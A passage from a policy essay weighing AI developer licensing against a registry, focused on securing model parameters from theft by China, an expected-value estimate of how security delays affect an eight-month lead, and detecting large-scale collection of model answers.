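Foreign developers would find a registry easier to join than a licensing system. Z.ai could complete a registration form as easily as OpenAI could, but American officials could hardly inspect a training run in Beijing. They would have to accept an unverified license application or exclude the model. Cloud companies could supply some of the missing information. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs rules requiring these companies to identify their customers, because otherwise it can't know how China uses rented computing power.

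### Whether a licence could protect a lead

Supporters of licensing can argue that it would help protect a domestic lead, which is worth little if someone can steal it. A licence could require a developer to have security for its model's parameters in place before training starts, as Salvador's procedure does. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can copy models or research secrets, and warns that developers are not on course to keep out a determined state without help.

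Suppose the American lead is eight months, and a theft would reduce it to nothing. With a 50 per cent chance of theft, the expected lead is four months. If security measures cut the chance to 20 per cent but delayed American models by a month, the expected lead would be 0.8 × 7, or 5.6 months. The measures would be worthwhile if the delay were under three months. If they cut the chance only to 45 per cent, a one-month delay would leave the country worse off.

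The example is too pessimistic because it treats a theft as a complete loss. A thief would still need chips to run the model, and Parrack points out that with nine times the computing power, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of an equally good model. The thief would also soon need to build or steal a successor.

A competitor could still learn from a model's answers even if the parameters were secure. To prevent this, developers have to detect customers who collect answers on a large scale, and they have begun to do so. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on such collection among the reasons why Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. A strict security condition would also in effect forbid open release, because a company that publishes its parameters gives foreign developers what they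 would otherwise have to steal.

Congress could impose security duties without requiring a licence. It could set a minimum standard for every registered developer and send inspectors to check compliance. Training could then start on time, but officials might discover a weakness only after a thief had exploited it.
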